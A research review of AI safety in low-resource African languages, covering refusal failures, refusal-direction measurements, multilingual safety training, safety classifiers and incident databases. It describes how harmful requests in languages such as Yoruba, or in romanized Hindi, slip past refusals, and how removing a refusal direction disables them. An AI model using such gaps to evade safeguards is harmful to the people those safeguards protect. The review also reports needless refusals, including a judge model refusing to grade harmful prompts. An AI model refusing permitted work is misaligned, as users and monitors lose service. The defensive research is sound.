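A model learns languages from web text and learns to refuse later, from a much smaller set of examples in far fewer languages. It can therefore be able to explain how to commit fraud in Swahili without having learned to refuse such requests in that language. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt named this problem "mismatched generalization" in 2023. GPT-4's answers to harmful requests written in cipher are another example.

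Shen and colleagues compared Llama 2, an open model from Meta, before and after safety training to find the stage at which the gap appears. They tested it in five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones, including Hausa and Igbo. The harmful rate again leaves out irrelevant responses, which instead lower the instruction-following rate.

| Version of Llama 2 (7B) | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Following rate, high-resource | Following rate, low-resource |
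|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Trained on translated safety examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The gap in the harmful rate was 3 points before safety training and 21 points in Meta's chat version, which fits mismatched generalization. The middle row is harder to explain that way, because Shen and colleagues had translated the same examples into all ten languages and a 13-point gap still opened. The model learned less from the same safety examples in languages it handled poorly. Even the chat version also misunderstood nearly two in three requests in the low-resource languages.

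The third explanation concerns tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads. Developers usually build the fixed list of possible tokens from text dominated by English and other common languages. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in a rare script may be split into single characters or even the bytes that store them. Amharic's Ge'ez script writes a consonant and its vowel as one character, and each character takes three bytes. The greeting *selam* has three characters, so in the worst case it becomes nine tokens, none of which means anything alone.

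*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral 7B answered an Amharic question about antidepressants with strings that are not Amharic words. Qwen2.5 replied in Chinese to a question about a secret mission, asking whether the user wanted to know the six most common pieces of laboratory equipment. The team published no token counts, so the examples can't separate the effect of splitting words into tokens from the effect of having seen little Amharic. The newer models in TukaBench deflected few of the translated Amharic prompts, so they probably handle the script better.

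### Measuring a refusal signal inside a model

Researchers have also looked for the cause inside the models. At each layer of its network, a model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers usually calculate a model's "refusal direction". They average the hidden states for many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless prompts.

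Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers. The invented ones below contain two.

| Language | Average, harmless prompts | Average, harmful prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (5, 4) | (4, 3) |
| Language X | (2, 6) | (1, 8) | (−1, 2) |

Suppose a new English prompt has the hidden state (4, 5). Subtracting the harmless average gives (3, 4). To project this onto the English direction, we multiply the matching numbers, add the products and divide by the direction's length, which is 5: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 5 = 4.8. An average harmful prompt in English scores 5, so the new prompt looks harmful.

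For an average harmful prompt in X, measured from X's own harmless average, the score is (−1 × 4 + 2 × 3) / 5 = 0.4. That is 8% of the English score, so X "retains" 8% of the English refusal signal. In general,

retained share = (r_English · r_X) / (r_English · r_English)

where each r is a language's difference and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding them up.

The model's hidden states in X moved by about 2.2, nearly half as far as in English, but mostly in another direction. The model may distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in X in a way that its refusals don't depend on, so the 8% doesn't mean that it detected only 8% of the harm.

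Good evidence shows that the English refusal direction affects refusals in other languages. When Wang and colleagues removed it from several open models, the models almost entirely stopped refusing in most of the 14 languages tested. Adding it increased refusals. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of harmful Yoruba requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 58% to 28%, and in most other languages it fell to zero.

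Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to hidden states that separate harmful from harmless prompts less cleanly outside English. Their figures only partly support this explanation. On a separation score with a maximum of 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Although German had the lowest score, the model failed to refuse under 4% of harmful requests in German, compared with 83% in Yoruba.

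### LoDNA: the signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong and colleagues applied this kind of measurement to four African languages. They built the LoDNA dataset from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations to make a literal version of each prompt, then rewrote it to fit local usage and settings. The table shows how much of the English signal each version retained at layer 16 of three open models.

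| Language | Mistral 7B, literal / localized | Llama 3.1 8B, literal / localized | Qwen2.5 7B, literal / localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Eleven of the twelve combinations retained less than 10%. Swahili in Llama was the only large exception. Half of the literal results were negative, meaning harmful prompts moved slightly away from the English direction. Localizing the prompts changed the result by at most about 3 points, so local content doesn't explain the weak signal.

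The choice of harmless prompts may explain some of it. The team took them from a prompt-safety dataset for English, a collection of English–Twi translations for Twi, and general instruction data for the other three languages. The Twi difference therefore comes from comparing dangerous questions with ordinary sentences, so it reflects topic and format as well as harm. The same problem affects the finding that the literal and localized directions were nearly identical, because the team subtracted the same harmless average from both.

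Oppong and colleagues did not test this method on a well-protected language other than English, which would have shown how much signal it finds when refusals work. They write that no suitable control language exists for models of this size, but Wang and colleagues had already found that Llama 3.1 8B refused more than 96% of harmful requests in German and Russian. Testing either language could at least have shown whether the method detects a working safeguard.

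Measuring at a single layer can also mislead, because a low similarity there may mean that the refusal signal is at another layer. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 14B in Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. At layer 30, where the English refusal direction worked best, the Bashkir direction had almost nothing in common with it. The similarity for Bashkir peaked later, at around layers 35 to 40, and for Tajik it peaked earlier.

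### Missing safety or missing comprehension

The amount of the English signal each language retained did not predict which language would have the most refusals, although it should have if the signal controlled behaviour. Oppong and colleagues estimated how likely the models were to produce any of a list of standard refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or the Swahili "Samahani". For literal prompts, the probability was 3.6% in Hausa and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. Yet Hausa retained almost none of the English signal, while Twi and Swahili averaged about 6% over the three models.

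The low probabilities are weak evidence about safety, because a model can decline using different words. For example, when asked in Swahili about opening a fake bank account, Llama replied that it was unable to open bank accounts, which the reviewer considered a cautious answer. However, reviewers rated Llama safer in Swahili than in the other African languages, which matches its 27% signal.

The team concludes that models often understand a harmful request but don't connect it to refusal. In its main example, Mistral agreed in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods. The paper's main text presents this as clear understanding, but the reviewer's note in the appendix records only "limited understanding". In Twi, the models plainly didn't understand. Qwen2.5 replied to one prompt in French, guessing that the language was Wolof, and another model invented a Bible verse.

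In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) designed a better test of this question. They paired each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one that differed by only a few words, then machine-translated both into 17 languages. They grouped the 18 languages, including English, into four tiers by amount of training text. For each language, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only the hidden states of three small open models.

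The classifiers scored at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, in the top three tiers, the third of which includes Swahili. In the lowest tier, scores for Yoruba and Zulu fell close to chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm in third-tier languages without refusing, but often fail to recognise it in the lowest tier. But the classifiers may only be picking up on the few words that differ, and a model can register a word like "bomb" without understanding what the user wants to do with it.

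The behavioural results are less convincing. Ifebi and colleagues removed only responses that were very short, garbled or in the wrong language, then counted every remaining response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. By that measure, 100% of Yoruba attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded. But the same model understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts in a different set tested by Anyanwu and colleagues, so it probably misunderstood most of the attacks that were counted as successful.

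Mismatched generalization is more plausible in Swahili. Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse 96% of the Swahili prompts, compared with 75% of the Yoruba prompts, even though the classifiers could still identify harmful Swahili prompts. Nobody scored these answers for comprehension, so it is unclear how many were harmful.

Minionese also shows that refusals can depend on the script a language is written in. Llama failed to refuse 15% of Hindi prompts in their usual script and 99% in Latin letters, which many Hindi speakers use when they type. Some of that increase may again come from Llama misunderstanding the prompts.

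A researcher can separate poor comprehension from missing safety training by adding harmless questions in the same language, as TukaBench does. If a model answers those well but also helps with the harmful ones, it lacks safety training. If it fails on both kinds of question, the researcher can't tell from its hidden states how it would behave if it understood the language. Zhang and colleagues' statistical model doesn't measure comprehension either.

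### Training on translated examples

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, training on translated safety examples lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages but only 10 in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning lowered it by 11 and 2 points, respectively. In the low-resource languages, the model that predicts which of two answers people prefer was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

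Shen and colleagues suggest that more text in these languages during the initial training would help. When they applied the same safety training to a version of Llama 2 already trained on additional multilingual text, the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups of languages, so the gap between them remained at 13 points. Training a model further on a language also doesn't teach it to refuse. AfriqueQwen, which its developers trained further on African languages without safety training, often answered harmful requests directly, even in English.

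Results on newer models are more encouraging. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani used preference training, which shows a model a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and makes the good one more likely. They trained two Llama 3.1 models, whose refusals other developers had already removed, on pairs in which the good answer was always a refusal. The table gives average attack success rates in six high-resource European languages and six with less text, such as Slovenian and Latvian.

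| Training | 8B model, high-resource | 8B model, less text | 70B model, high-resource | 70B model, less text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English pairs only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Equal numbers in all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Training on English pairs alone removed most of the harmful answers in every group. In the languages with less text, adding the other languages made the larger model much safer and the smaller one slightly less safe. In Slovenian, attacks on the larger model succeeded 20% of the time after English-only training and 1.5% after balanced training. The balanced set also had twelve times as many pairs, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data. All twelve languages have far more text than Yoruba. The original models had also already been through safety training, which may have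 made refusals easier to restore.

### Extending English refusals to other languages

Some methods try to avoid collecting safe answers in each language by adjusting the model so that a harmful request in a poorly protected language activates the safeguards it already has in English or Chinese. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training a model to imitate its own safe behaviour in high-resource languages. The training covered only four of the ten languages tested, but harmful answers also became less common in Swahili and Javanese, which it did not cover.

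*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) changes only the small set of weights most closely tied to safety. It calculates a correction that brings harmful prompts in other languages closer to the states that lead to refusal. The gains were largest in low-resource languages and in very small models, which had the most room to improve. *LASA* (2026) instead aligns the model's representations of meaning, using training data in English, Chinese and Korean. Its ten test languages include only one African language, Swahili, which is probably one of the easier African languages.

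Adding the English refusal direction by hand would be a cruder version of the same idea. In Ivanova's test, it reduced the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. But it can make a model refuse harmless requests.

### The cost in needless refusals

Lemofouet and colleagues review many such methods but give no figures for needless refusals. The largest improvement they report is a 99% reduction in toxic output in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English, which is weak evidence of how well the methods would work in Hausa or Twi. They also conclude that researchers have hardly tested these methods in African languages.

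The most useful recent result comes from *How I Aligned Your Model*, which is newer than the review. It reports both harmful answers and needless refusals in up to 60 languages. The team generated training prompts in 44 languages, pairing harmful requests with harmless ones built from the same sentence. They first trained models on refusals and helpful answers, then added preference training on the models' own responses. The table compares four existing chat models before and after both steps.

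| Model | Harmful answers | Needless refusals | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63 → 51 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80 → 72 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83 → 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84 → 69 |

Harmful answers fell in all four models, by similar amounts in the languages used in training and those left out. Needless refusals became less common in both Apertus models but seven times as common in Olmo. For Llama, the first training step raised the rate to 14.1%, and preference training then lowered it to 5.3%. On OR-Bench, a separate English test of needless refusals, Llama's rate still rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. The team's judge classified about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so some of those refusals were correct.

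If 10 of every 1,000 messages to Olmo were harmful, then at the rates in the table, the training would prevent about two harmful answers and cause about 170 more needless refusals. In real use, the number of needless refusals would be much lower, because the harmless test prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones and most everyday messages don't. Human reviewers also agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time.

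All four models lost 7 to 16 points on the maths test, which the team attributes mainly to the first training step. Language models graded all the responses. An irrelevant answer counts as neither harmful nor a needless refusal, so a model with very poor Amharic comprehension could score well on both measures.

Developers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Lemofouet and colleagues cite work by Upadhayay and Behzadan showing that training a model on a new language can do this even when all the new text is harmless. A company that adapts an open model to Twi should therefore retest its refusals in both English and Twi.

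## Safety classifiers for African languages: UbuntuGuard and AfriGuard

A developer who can't retrain a model to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba can still put a safety classifier in front of it. The classifier can be far smaller than the model because it only has to label text as safe or unsafe, but it still has to label Yoruba text accurately.

### What an F1 score leaves out

Developers usually build a classifier by training a language model further on labelled examples. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team did this for the Chinese company Alibaba. The team listed the kinds of harm to detect and had language models write prompts for each. They paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign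 of harm. Other models then voted on labels for the unlabelled examples, and the team checked this method against a small set that people had labelled. The finished collection had 1.19 million examples.

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its labels with human ones. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags. The usual headline number, F1, combines the two:

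F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, but very different classifiers can have the same middling F1. The invented counts below cover two languages, each with 1,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Language X | Language Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 60 | 96 |
| Harmful messages missed | 40 | 4 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 10 | 76 |
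| Precision | 86% | 56% |
| Recall | 60% | 96% |
| F1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The classifier misses four in ten harmful messages in X. In Y it misses almost none, but it also blocks 76 harmless ones. Someone who saw only the F1 scores would conclude that it works equally well in both languages.

### Which languages classifiers officially cover

*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's ShieldGemma as mainly an English classifier and lists the eight languages that Meta's Llama Guard officially supports: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. PolyGuard (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), built to widen coverage, handles those eight and nine more: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian and Swedish. None of these 17 languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa.

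Qwen3Guard officially supports 119 languages and dialects, but 13 languages make up 94% of its training data, with Chinese and English alone accounting for almost half. The remaining languages share 5.64%, or about 67,000 examples. Zhao and colleagues machine-translated their material into only 15 additional languages, and their two multilingual tests cover 40 and 17 languages, so more than half of the 119 went untested. For most of them, "support" seems to mean that the underlying model was trained on text in the language. That may be enough for the classifier to recognise harm, but it would need to be tested.

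Commercial tools have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues tested moderation services from OpenAI, Google and Perspective API on a multilingual set of toxic prompts and found that F1 scores were 7 to 15 points lower across other languages than in English. Averages like these can hide near-total failure in a single language. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's service on a Singaporean benchmark and measured an F1 of 64% in Singlish, the local variety of English, and 7% in Tamil.

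A classifier trained on plenty of data in a language can still perform poorly in some places where people speak it. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested classifiers on messages from Taiwan. Qwen3Guard, trained on roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts, wrongly flagged 21 of the 532 harmless messages in its strict mode, and 18 of those were about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. Llama Guard missed 44% of the harmful messages, many of which used local slang or were disguised as gossip questions. Classifiers could easily have similar problems with Swahili, which people speak in several countries with different laws and politics.

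### UbuntuGuard: rules written for African settings

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo et al., 2026) tested whether classifiers could apply locally relevant rules. It started from English questions that 155 health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written for a Google-led project. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how an assistant should respond in that country. Two other models then wrote a conversation in which the assistant followed the rules and another in which it broke at least one, and the classifiers had to tell the two apart.

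The team used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into African languages, then scored the translations automatically. The conversations scored above 90% in every language except Tumbuka, which scored close to zero and was dropped. The rules scored much lower, averaging 43% in Igbo and 54% in Yoruba, compared with 93% in Swahili. After removing pairs in which either the rules or the conversation scored 70% or less, the team had 2,307 test items in ten languages: Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja (another name for Chichewa), Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. The team based the 70% cut-off on checks by four volunteers, who each reviewed 20 items in one language.

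The team tested eight classifiers and seven general-purpose models. The table gives F1 scores for all eight classifiers and two of the general models.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 37% | 2% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 45% | 38% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64% | 30% | 42% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58% | 61% | 61% |
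| CultureGuard 8B | 87% | 70% | 67% |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82% | 68% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95% | 81% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 99% | 88% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general) | 98% | 83% | 81% |

The first five classifiers have fixed definitions of harm, whereas DynaGuard and the two gpt-oss-safeguard models can apply whatever rules the operator supplies. A low English score for Llama Guard may therefore mean only that its rules differ from the test's. The change in score from English to the African languages is more informative, and every model except PolyGuard got worse.

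Most of the drop from the English scores must come from the language or the translation, because the English versions had the same African settings and local rules, and the best models scored 97–99% on them. TukaBench supports this conclusion, since its local prompts were harder in English too. Abdullahi and colleagues, however, attribute the losses partly to missing cultural knowledge.

CultureGuard missed fewer violations in the African languages than in English, yet its F1 was 20 points lower. It must therefore have raised many more false alarms in the African languages, which F1 alone doesn't show.

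The middle column shows that both gpt-oss-safeguard models and six of the seven general models did better when the rules stayed in English, so a company moderating Hausa conversations probably shouldn't translate its rulebook into Hausa. The weaker translations of the rules may explain part of the difference.

Differences between the languages are harder to interpret. When everything was in the African language, models misclassified 24% of items in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. But only 39 Nyanja items and 74 Luganda items passed the filter, and all the models were tested on the same ones, so a few unusual items could have changed how the languages ranked. The filter also removed about three-quarters of the Igbo items, leaving only those that a machine could translate well.

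### AfriGuard: near chance on clear-cut cases

*AfriGuard*, published in October 2026, is larger and relies more on native speakers. It covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. For each language, the model Grok 3 wrote about 500 scenarios set in countries where people speak the language, then two harmless and two harmful prompts per scenario. One Swahili pair consists of a harmless question about how to register a charity in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and a harmful request for help impersonating a refugee agency to collect donations. Three native speakers per language labelled the prompts, and annotators reviewed the machine translations. The test set has about 1,000 prompts per language.

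Nearly half of the specialised classifiers scored 53.1% or less in the African languages, measured by a weighted average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. Random guessing would score about 50%, because half of the prompts are harmful. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard, another open classifier, mostly missed harmful prompts, like the classifier in language X above. The others mostly flagged harmless prompts, as in Y.

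The prompts were probably easy to classify, which makes these results look even worse. Grok 3 was instructed to write harmful prompts that were "highly dangerous or illegal" and harmless ones that were plainly benign. All three annotators agreed on about 99% of the prompts, so the set contains few borderline cases.

General-purpose models did much better. The best open one, AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, is adapted to African languages and scored 90.6%. It is about the same size as several of the classifiers that scored near chance, so proficiency in the languages seems to matter more here than specialised safety training.

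### When bad writing looks like a refusal

The AfriGuard team also had GPT-5.6 Sol grade models' responses to the prompts. It scored the handling of risk and the quality of the language separately, each from 0 to 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
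| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 88 | 47 | 74 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55 | 77 | 46 | 74 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 47 | 67 | 6 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 76 | 8 | 74 |

Models that wrote poorly also tended to score poorly on safety. Many of their responses were harmless only because they were incoherent, incomplete or off-topic. *AfriGuard* describes this as "incidental non-assistance", which resembles a deflection in TukaBench.

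The two scores are linked partly because the judge was instructed not to credit such answers as safe. That rule is sensible, but it means the table can't show how often poor language leads to harmful answers. Human reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba accepted at least 87% of the judge's labels. That is higher than the agreement in TukaBench, but the reviewers could see the judge's labels, as in the safety institutes' first test.

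Finding a model to act as judge was also difficult. Claude Fable 5 failed to return a judgment on 63% of the harmful prompts in English and 71% of those in African languages, apparently because of its own safeguards. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on 5% in English and 36% in African languages. A company that uses such a model to monitor conversations could miss many of the most important cases, especially in African languages.

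The team also trained a small refusal detector. It scored over 90% in both English and the African languages, while an existing multilingual detector scored below 70%. These scores may overstate how well it works, because every harmful prompt in the data is paired with a refusal and every harmless prompt with a helpful answer. The detector receives both the prompt and the response, so it could score perfectly using the prompt alone. A fair test would include harmful prompts that a model answered, which are the most important cases for a monitor to catch.

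### Two small classifiers

Large classifiers are expensive to run on every message, so the AfriGuard team also built a small one, AfroXLMR-Guard. It has 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and is built on a model that two team members had helped adapt to African languages. Across the ten languages, it was competitive with ShieldGemma 9B, which is over thirty times larger. But ShieldGemma averaged only 53.1%, barely better than chance, so this comparison is a weak test. AfroXLMR-Guard also had an advantage because its training prompts came from the same process as the test prompts. It did better in English than in the African languages, and its accuracy on real messages is unknown.

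LionGuard 2 is a small classifier in daily use in Singapore. The government's technology agency built it for Singlish, Chinese, Malay and, to a limited extent, Tamil. OpenAI's embedding model first turns each message into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A small network with 0.85 million parameters then uses these numbers to classify the message as safe or unsafe. Tan and colleagues trained only this network, which takes up 3.2 megabytes and trains in under two minutes on an ordinary processor.

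LionGuard 2's developers trained it on 26,207 texts, about a fiftieth of Qwen3Guard's collection, and most were comments from Singaporean forums. The classifier averaged an F1 of 80.3% when trained on the local comments alone, 45.3% on public English datasets alone, and 81.5% on both. It scored between 78% and 88% in Singlish, Chinese and Malay on RabakBench, a Singaporean benchmark that shares an author with LionGuard 2, ahead of all the commercial and open classifiers in the comparison.

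Singapore's classifier scored 67% in Tamil, behind Google's Model Armor and Llama Guard 4. Its training data contained almost no Tamil, so it depended on how well OpenAI's embeddings represent the language. A Yoruba or Twi version would face the same limit and would have to send every message through an American company's service. The final classification step is therefore easier to copy than the embeddings. A team in Nigeria would probably do better to combine Singapore's approach to local data with an open African model like the one behind AfroXLMR-Guard.

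### Translating into English first

A cheaper option is to translate each message into English and run an existing English classifier. Nearly every model in both benchmarks did better on English text, which is the best evidence for this approach. In UbuntuGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B scored 97% on English conversations and 85% on African-language ones under the same kind of English rules. In AfriGuard, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points higher on the English versions of the prompts than on the African-language versions.

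Those gaps are closer to an upper limit on how much translation could help, because the English texts in both benchmarks are the originals and the African-language versions are translations of them. A working system would have to translate a message written in Yoruba, for example, and classify the result, including any translation errors. Neither study tested this. AfriqueQwen3.5 4B also did slightly better on the African-language prompts than on the English ones, so translation may not help a classifier that knows the language well.

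Mistranslation can remove the harmful meaning from a text before it reaches the classifier. The Bengali prompt in MultiJail that changed from stealing a car to warming one up would have passed any English classifier. Tan and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a language model to translate Singaporean comments into Malay and Tamil for training. The translations lowered the classifier's scores, and the team removed them, suspecting that they had lost toxic meaning.

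Translation is most likely to fail on slang and mixed languages. Llama Guard missed a vulgar Taiwanese expression, a Hokkien word written with Chinese characters chosen for their sound, and a translator that reads the characters literally would miss it too. Chu and colleagues also point out that the same Mandarin word means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often "wife" elsewhere. When a message mixes Swahili and English, the system also has to decide which parts to translate before it can begin.

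Translating text for an English classifier is still a reasonable stopgap for a company that has nothing else, particularly for Swahili, where machine translation is relatively good. It is least dependable for languages like Tumbuka, where the translation might lose most of the original meaning.

### What false alarms cost

Benchmarks understate the share of flags that are false alarms in real use, because many of their prompts are harmful and most real messages aren't. Suppose the classifier in language Y receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them harmful. At the same error rates, it would flag 96 of the harmful messages and about 836 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

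This has happened in practice with a small Polish classifier trained by Krasnodębska and colleagues. It reached an F1 of 0.935 on a test set in which 78% of the texts were harmful. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 32% of its flags were correct on 3,000 randomly chosen messages from Polish chatbot users. The multilingual classifiers did worse. People checked every flagged message against each classifier's own definition of harm.

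| Classifier | Messages flagged | Flags that were correct | All messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 2.8% | 78% | 0.6% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard (Krasnodębska and colleagues) | 6.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 10.8% | 14% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 19.4% | 11% | 17.2% |

Wróbel and colleagues built Bielik Guard themselves. The table also doesn't show how much harm each classifier missed, because nobody checked the unflagged messages. Still, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged about one message in six in a language that it officially supports and has far more text than Yoruba. False alarms could well be more common in African languages, since most of the classifiers in AfriGuard tended to over-flag there.

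For a Yoruba speaker, this could mean that a chatbot refuses to explain how to register a charity or what the law allows. Bilingual users can switch to English, but people who speak only Yoruba lose the service. If the company sends flagged messages to human reviewers instead, the few who read Yoruba will spend most of their time on harmless messages. Wróbel and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms also erode trust and may lead people to turn the safeguard off.

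Making a classifier less sensitive can also make it miss more harmful prompts. When the team corrected Bielik Guard's tendency to flag too many messages about crime, wrongly flagged messages fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught on a test about crime also fell, from 70% to 56%.

A false alarm does less damage if the system does something other than block. Bielik Guard's designers want the chatbot to offer a crisis helpline when the classifier detects talk of self-harm, which does little harm to someone who didn't need it. For Hausa or Twi speakers, that would require a helpline whose staff speak their language.

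## How incident databases cover Africa and its languages

When a company's classifiers miss a harmful request in Hausa, the public learns of any resulting harm only if someone discovers it another way and records it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the AI Incident Database both keep such records. Software compiles the OECD's entries from news articles, while editors compile the database's entries from documents that they or members of the public submit.

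### From a news article to an OECD entry

The OECD gets its news from Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The OECD retrieves the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A language model, GPT-4o mini, reads each event's summary and discards events that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles the same way, and the event takes their most common label. Another model reads three of the articles and fills in a title, a summary, the country and the type of harm. This produces 10 to 30 new entries a day (the OECD gives both figures).

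The OECD is still developing a way for the public to submit incidents. For now, an event is recorded only if it appears in an article that Event Registry collects and tags. A complaint to a clinic or a warning in a WhatsApp group won't be recorded unless a journalist writes about it.

The methodology doesn't specify which languages the monitor covers. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the method used before November 2024, refers only to English articles. The monitor has since used at least some news in other languages. The OECD's *Global AI Deepfakes Fuel Election and Disinformation Crisis* (2025), for example, is based on an article in French. Other recent entries cover a dispute between neighbours in a Vietnamese province and a fake video of a doctor in the Turkish city of Samsun. These stories are so local that the sources were probably in Vietnamese and Turkish. But there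 is no clear evidence that the monitor uses news in Swahili, Amharic or Yoruba.

Even if it does, the models still have to classify the articles correctly. The OECD's older classifier found 90% of the incidents in a test set, and 89% of the items it flagged were incidents. The OECD gives no such figures for GPT-4o, either overall or by language.

The country labels can also be wrong. Researchers who helped build the monitor searched it for Slovenia and found two entries (Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, 2024, *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*). One was about Microsoft's carbon emissions, and its only visible link to Slovenia was a remark in an article that Microsoft used more electricity than the country. The OECD has replaced that labelling system, but the entries behind any small national count are still worth checking.

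### Editors and public submissions

Anyone can submit a document to the AI Incident Database through a web form. It is usually a news story, but it can also be a court filing, a regulator's notice or, if there is no better evidence, a social media post. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to check that the document describes a specific event and identifies an AI system, that the system helped cause the event, that someone suffered harm or nearly did, and that the evidence is good enough. A chatbot's wrong answer usually fails these checks if nobody relied on it.

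The database indexed only English reports until August 2022, when *Multilingual Incident Reporting* (McGregor and Varela, 2022) announced that the database would accept reports in 133 languages. These include Swahili, Yoruba, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo and Zulu, but not Wolof or Nigerian Pidgin. The system tags each report with its source language and machine-translates it.

The AI Incident Database is available to readers in far fewer languages. The site was at first only in English and Spanish, because the team had people who could correct translations in those two languages and didn't trust machine translation in the languages it handles worst. French was added later, but the French version of the *General public of Kenya* page still shows incident descriptions in English.

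The database can accept a report in Yoruba, but someone has to find and submit it. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. Most submitters had sent only one report, but a handful had sent hundreds each. The most active were current or former editors, so coverage depends heavily on what a few people can search for and read. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to search local outlets and use non-English terms "when feasible", and warn that the database probably over-represents wealthy countries and English-language reporting.

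### Africa's share of the records

*Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (Iradukunda, 2026) reports that African countries accounted for an average of about 1.3% of incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% of records in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Most of these involved deepfakes, scams and fraud.

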